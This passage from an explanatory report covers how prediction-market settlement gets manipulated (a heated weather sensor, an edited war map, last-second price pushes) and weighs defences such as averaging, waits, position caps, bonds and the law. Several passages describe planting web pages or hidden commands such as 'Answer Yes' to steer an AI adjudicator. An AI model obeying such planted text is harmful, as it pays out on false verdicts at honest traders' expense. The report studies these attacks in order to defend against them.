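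Chaos Labs' *Chaos Proofs Oracles* describes a system, built for a market on the 2024 US presidential election, that combines such proofs with a language model. The market names its news sources in advance, the oracle proves that the articles came from those sources unaltered, and the model extracts the winner. *VET Your Agent* (2025) applies witnessed connections to AI agents. Creators on Delphi's test version pasted in the model's output themselves, and this method could have shown that they copied it faithfully. But a creator could still have run the model five times and submitted the proof of whichever run gave the answer they preferred.

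The edited map of Myrnohrad would have passed all these checks. Zhang and colleagues assume an honest server and treat its response as the truth, and the institute's server did send out a map with a red intersection. Accounts differ on whether the patch was there at the deadline, and a witnessed copy would have settled only that. The Paris readings would also have passed, since they came from Météo-France. So would a false report on a bettor's own website, since these proofs have the same limit as Oraclize's. TLSNotary states that it "does not solve the 'oracle problem'".

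Proof of source is more useful against a site that shows different pages to different visitors. In the GenLayer example, a publisher who saw eight chapters could prove that the translator's server had sent only eight, even if it had sent the validators twelve. This would help only if the contract accepted the proof as evidence and the two visits were close enough in time to rule out an ordinary update.

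### A minute's average instead of a single price

The best evidence on timing comes from Dai, Jia and Yu's *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026), the study of Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin bets that CryptoNexa reported on. The bets began in February and settled on a single price reading until August 2026. After they began, net buying or selling on Binance in the last ten seconds of each period rose by about 50 percent. It rose most when the odds were nearly even and a small price change could decide the bet. The price reversals that followed point to manipulation, since real news would not normally cause them.

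Dai and colleagues, at Stanford and Singapore Management University, classed the 10 percent of periods with the most unusual closing bursts as manipulated. Outcomes that traders had priced at 90 percent or more lost 34 percent of the time when a burst went against them, compared with 1 percent in normal periods. Only 821 of about 243,000 wallets met the researchers' test for manipulators. Over two months, those wallets made $8.2 million in the manipulated periods, while retail traders lost $7.6 million. The researchers inferred manipulation from trades and profits, without direct evidence of intent. Some bursts may have been reactions to late news, which can also overturn a nearly certain bet.

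In August, after the press had reported the study, Polymarket began to settle these bets on an average price, taken over the final 60 seconds from 14 August. If a push moves the price by $h$ for a time $t$, and the average covers a time $T$, the settlement price moves by

$$h \times \frac{t}{T}.$$

A ten-second push therefore has a sixth of its former effect. The table compares the 79 days before the change with 79 days after it.

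| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Extra trading in the last ten seconds, compared with 2025 | 30% | 13% |
| Near-certain outcomes that lost when a burst went against them | 27.1% | 2.5% |
| Near-certain outcomes that lost in normal periods | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Suspected manipulators' profit in manipulated periods | $7.4 million | $8,000 |

The fall in profits somewhat exaggerates the effect. The researchers chose these 921 wallets because they had made money before the change, so some decline was likely anyway. Also, only 323 of them still traded the contract afterwards. The second row, which does not depend on that choice, shows almost the same improvement.

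A longer betting period also helped. Polymarket's 15-minute contract used the same kind of single reading, but closing trades rose by only about 7 percent and prices did not reverse. Over 15 minutes, ordinary trading has more time to move the price away from its starting level, so a push of a given size decides fewer bets.

### Applying the same rules to the thermometer and the map

If Polymarket had settled its Paris bets on the highest one-hour average, a sensor reading 5°C too high for 12 minutes on the evening of 15 April would have raised that hour's average by only 1°C, from 16.9°C to 17.9°C. The station had already recorded 18.8°C that afternoon, so the spike would probably not have set the day's high. To exceed 18.8°C, the tamperer would have had to keep the sensor 5°C too warm for about 23 minutes, or 10°C too warm for 12 minutes.

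A median, the middle value when all the readings are in order, is harder to shift by heating the sensor. The tamperer would have to keep the sensor hot for more than half the hour, no matter how hot it got. But traders would then be betting on an unfamiliar figure instead of the high that weather services publish.

A platform could save a copy of the map every hour and require the intersection to be red in most of them. By 404 Media's account, the Myrnohrad patch may have been visible for the last 18 of the 24 hours before the deadline, long enough to pass this test. By the institute's account, it appeared only that night and would have failed. Copies from the 24 hours *after* the deadline would probably have exposed the patch in either case, because it was gone by morning. But using those later copies would have required a different market rule, because the actual one counted ground that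 Russia captured and then lost.

The platform would have to make these copies itself. Chaos Labs points out that the Wayback Machine, the best-known public web archive, misses some pages, visits others infrequently and does badly with pages that rely on JavaScript, as most interactive maps do.

A simple 48-hour wait after the deadline would also have helped with the map, because it would have lasted until the end of 17 November, the day the institute apologised. In Paris, Polymarket kept using the same sensor for 13 days after the first spike, so a short wait would have done little unless someone had to check the reading against nearby stations.

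Waiting costs traders money because they can't use their winnings. At an interest rate of 5 percent a year, a week's delay on $10,000 costs about $9.60. That is a small price to protect a large political bet, but a two-day wait would ruin a five-minute one. Trading also has to stop at the deadline, which didn't happen in the missile market.

A wait also gives losing bettors time to put pressure on people like Fabian. The platform could save the source at the deadline, read it again after the wait and pay only if the two versions match. An attacker would have to keep the false version in place throughout the wait to win. But a single change to the page would be enough to block a payment, so people would have to decide cases where the versions differ.

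These rules work best when an attack gets more expensive or more conspicuous the longer it lasts, such as pushing up a price or heating a sensor. A planted web page costs nothing extra to leave online for a week, and the adjudicator would find the same false report each time it read the page. Waiting helps against such a page only if someone publishes a rebuttal in time and the adjudicator's search accepts pages written after the event.

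### Limits on bets

A platform can also limit what a successful attack earns. Rearranging the condition for a profitable attack gives the largest position at which tampering does not pay:

$$n \le \frac{K + qF}{p - \pi}.$$

In the invented bet on rain in Los Angeles, the limit is about 6,670 contracts. In the Paris bet, contracts cost just over half a cent each. If heating the sensor works 90 percent of the time, and expenses plus the expected penalty come to $700, the limit is about 780 contracts. The winning account held roughly 21,500. A platform that can't estimate $p$ can assume the worst case, in which the attack always works and the contracts cost almost nothing. The largest safe payout is then $K + qF$, or $700 in the Paris example.

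Dai and colleagues list such caps among possible remedies but did not test one. A cap has to cover every market that depends on the same source, since one altered reading can settle several bets. It also fails if a bettor can open 30 accounts. NPR's *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases* (2026) reports that Polymarket's US site requires real identities but its larger international site allows anonymous trading. Tupikova's *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (2026) reports that a new federal rule requires US exchanges to collect data on traders' identities and introduces a new reporting system on 29 January 2027. The rule should make caps easier to enforce on those exchanges.

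A cap on the total amount bet in a market can be enforced without identifying traders, but it also turns away honest ones and makes prices less informative. The loss might be modest on a large exchange, because strict caps would mainly affect bets that depend on one map, one sensor or one small website. Sports reportedly make up more than 85 percent of trading on Kalshi, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets*, and many outlets report the score of a major game.

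### Bonds and human appeals

A bond is meant to make a false answer expensive. QuillAudits' *Prediction Market Security* (2026), from a company that sells security audits, warns that a bond has little effect if it is small compared with the money in the market. Let $B$ be the bond and $d$ the chance that someone challenges the false answer and wins. Leaving aside the price of the contracts, proposing the false answer pays if

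$$(1 - d)G > dB.$$

With Polymarket's typical bond of $750 and a gain of $20,000, proposing a false answer is profitable on average unless the chance of a successful challenge is above 96 percent. If that chance is 90 percent, the bond has to be about $2,220 to remove the expected profit. But anyone who objects has to post an equal bond, and a trader with $300 at stake may not have $2,220 to spare.

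An AI adjudicator can make bonds work in the attacker's favour. Someone who plants a page doesn't have to propose an answer, because the adjudicator reads the page and gives the false answer. The attacker therefore risks no bond, while an honest trader has to post one to object. A platform could reduce this unfairness by requiring a small bond for the first objection and a larger one only for later appeals, or by paying to review any objection that includes new evidence.

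Human reviewers can make checks that the adjudicator may not be able to make, such as telephoning the institute to ask whether a map is final. But bettors can threaten or bribe them, as they tried to do with journalists, and reviewers may have bets of their own, as some of UMA's voters did. An exchange could forbid its reviewers to bet, check their names against its trading records, and draw them at random only after a dispute begins, so that bettors have less time to find them. A reviewer could still bet through a friend, and on an anonymous platform nobody can check whether reviewers obey the ban.

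### The duty of US exchanges

US law requires exchanges registered with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal derivatives regulator, to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". In March 2026 the CFTC's staff issued an advisory on applying this rule to prediction markets. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2026) lists manipulation analysis and settlement data among the advisory's main concerns. The staff expect an exchange to name its data sources in certain filings and assess their "reliability, objectivity, and manipulation resistance", as quoted by InGame, a gambling news site. According to ZwillGen, another law firm, the staff also strongly encourage exchanges to use official league data or government reports instead of a consensus of sources not yet named.

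An AI adjudicator that searches the open web relies on that kind of consensus, so a US exchange would probably find it easier to justify an adjudicator that reads a named source. But official sources are not always secure, as the Paris thermometer showed.

On 4 December 2026 the CFTC approved a further rule on prediction markets, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026). The June proposal behind it, CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), concerned contracts on war, terrorism, assassination, gaming and unlawful acts, which the regulator may ban as contrary to the public interest. The proposed grounds for a ban included threats to market integrity and doubts about an exchange's capacity to run the contract. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CFTC Issues Prediction Market Notice of Proposed Rulemaking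 on Public Interest Determinations* (2026) explains that this test adds to the duty to avoid contracts that are easy to manipulate. A US exchange that wanted to list a bet like the one on Myrnohrad could therefore run into trouble both because the bet concerns a war and because the map used to settle it could be manipulated.

The regulator has also considered people who change the event itself. In September it warned that bets on whether someone will say a word, meet a person or attend an event carry a heightened risk of manipulation, according to Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks*.

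Enforcement is weaker than the rules suggest. NPR reports that the CFTC has done little to police these markets and has largely left that to the companies. Polymarket has a team of 16 and a system that produces hundreds of alerts a day about election bets. An unnamed source said the company has referred at least two cases to the CFTC. Its head of investigations told NPR that the team has always been able to identify possible suspects, even among people trading in cryptocurrency. But NPR describes the international site, which took the bets on Myrnohrad and Paris, as essentially unregulated. Shaw (2026) argues in *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on Prediction Markets* that regulators friendly to the industry are misapplying the law and restricting their own powers.

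### Whether planting a page is a crime

Physical tampering is the easiest case to prosecute. Article 323-2 of the French Penal Code punishes anyone who obstructs or distorts the operation of an automated data system with up to five years in prison and a €150,000 fine. Heating a weather sensor so that it feeds false readings into such a system appears to fit, and Météo-France's complaint alleged such tampering. If the chance of conviction were only 5 percent, the expected penalty from the maximum fine alone would be €7,500, many times the $119 staked on the best-known Paris bet.

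A bettor who plants a page changes only their own website. A prosecutor could argue that a hidden command distorts the operation of an adjudicator that follows it. That argument is harder to make about a false weather report, because the adjudicator processes the report as its designers intended.

Laws against fraud and market manipulation fit the false report better. CFTC regulations forbid schemes to defraud any person or to manipulate the price of a listed contract, as Morrison Foerster's *CFTC Issues Notable Prediction Markets Advisory and Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* explains. These rules seem to cover publishing an invented rainfall figure to collect money from other traders. The bettor might argue that only a machine read the page, so nobody was deceived. Britain's Fraud Act 2006 largely defeats that argument, because it covers a false representation submitted to a system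 or device, with or without human involvement. It is less certain how an American court would treat the argument.

A hidden command such as "Answer Yes" can't be true or false, so the defence that worked for Eisenberg on wire fraud might work here too. A prosecutor would do better to rely on the ban on manipulative schemes. The hardest case is a true sentence that misleads the model, such as the accurate note about a phone's later sale date. The prosecutor would have to prove that the bettor published it to corrupt the verdict, and the bet would probably be the main evidence.

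A platform can act before the courts settle these questions. Its terms of use can ban planting evidence, and it can hold large winnings for a week while it investigates. If it finds a planted page, it can cancel the payout, which is much easier than recovering money from an anonymous wallet. The platform would then be judging its own customers, so an honest winner would need somewhere to appeal.
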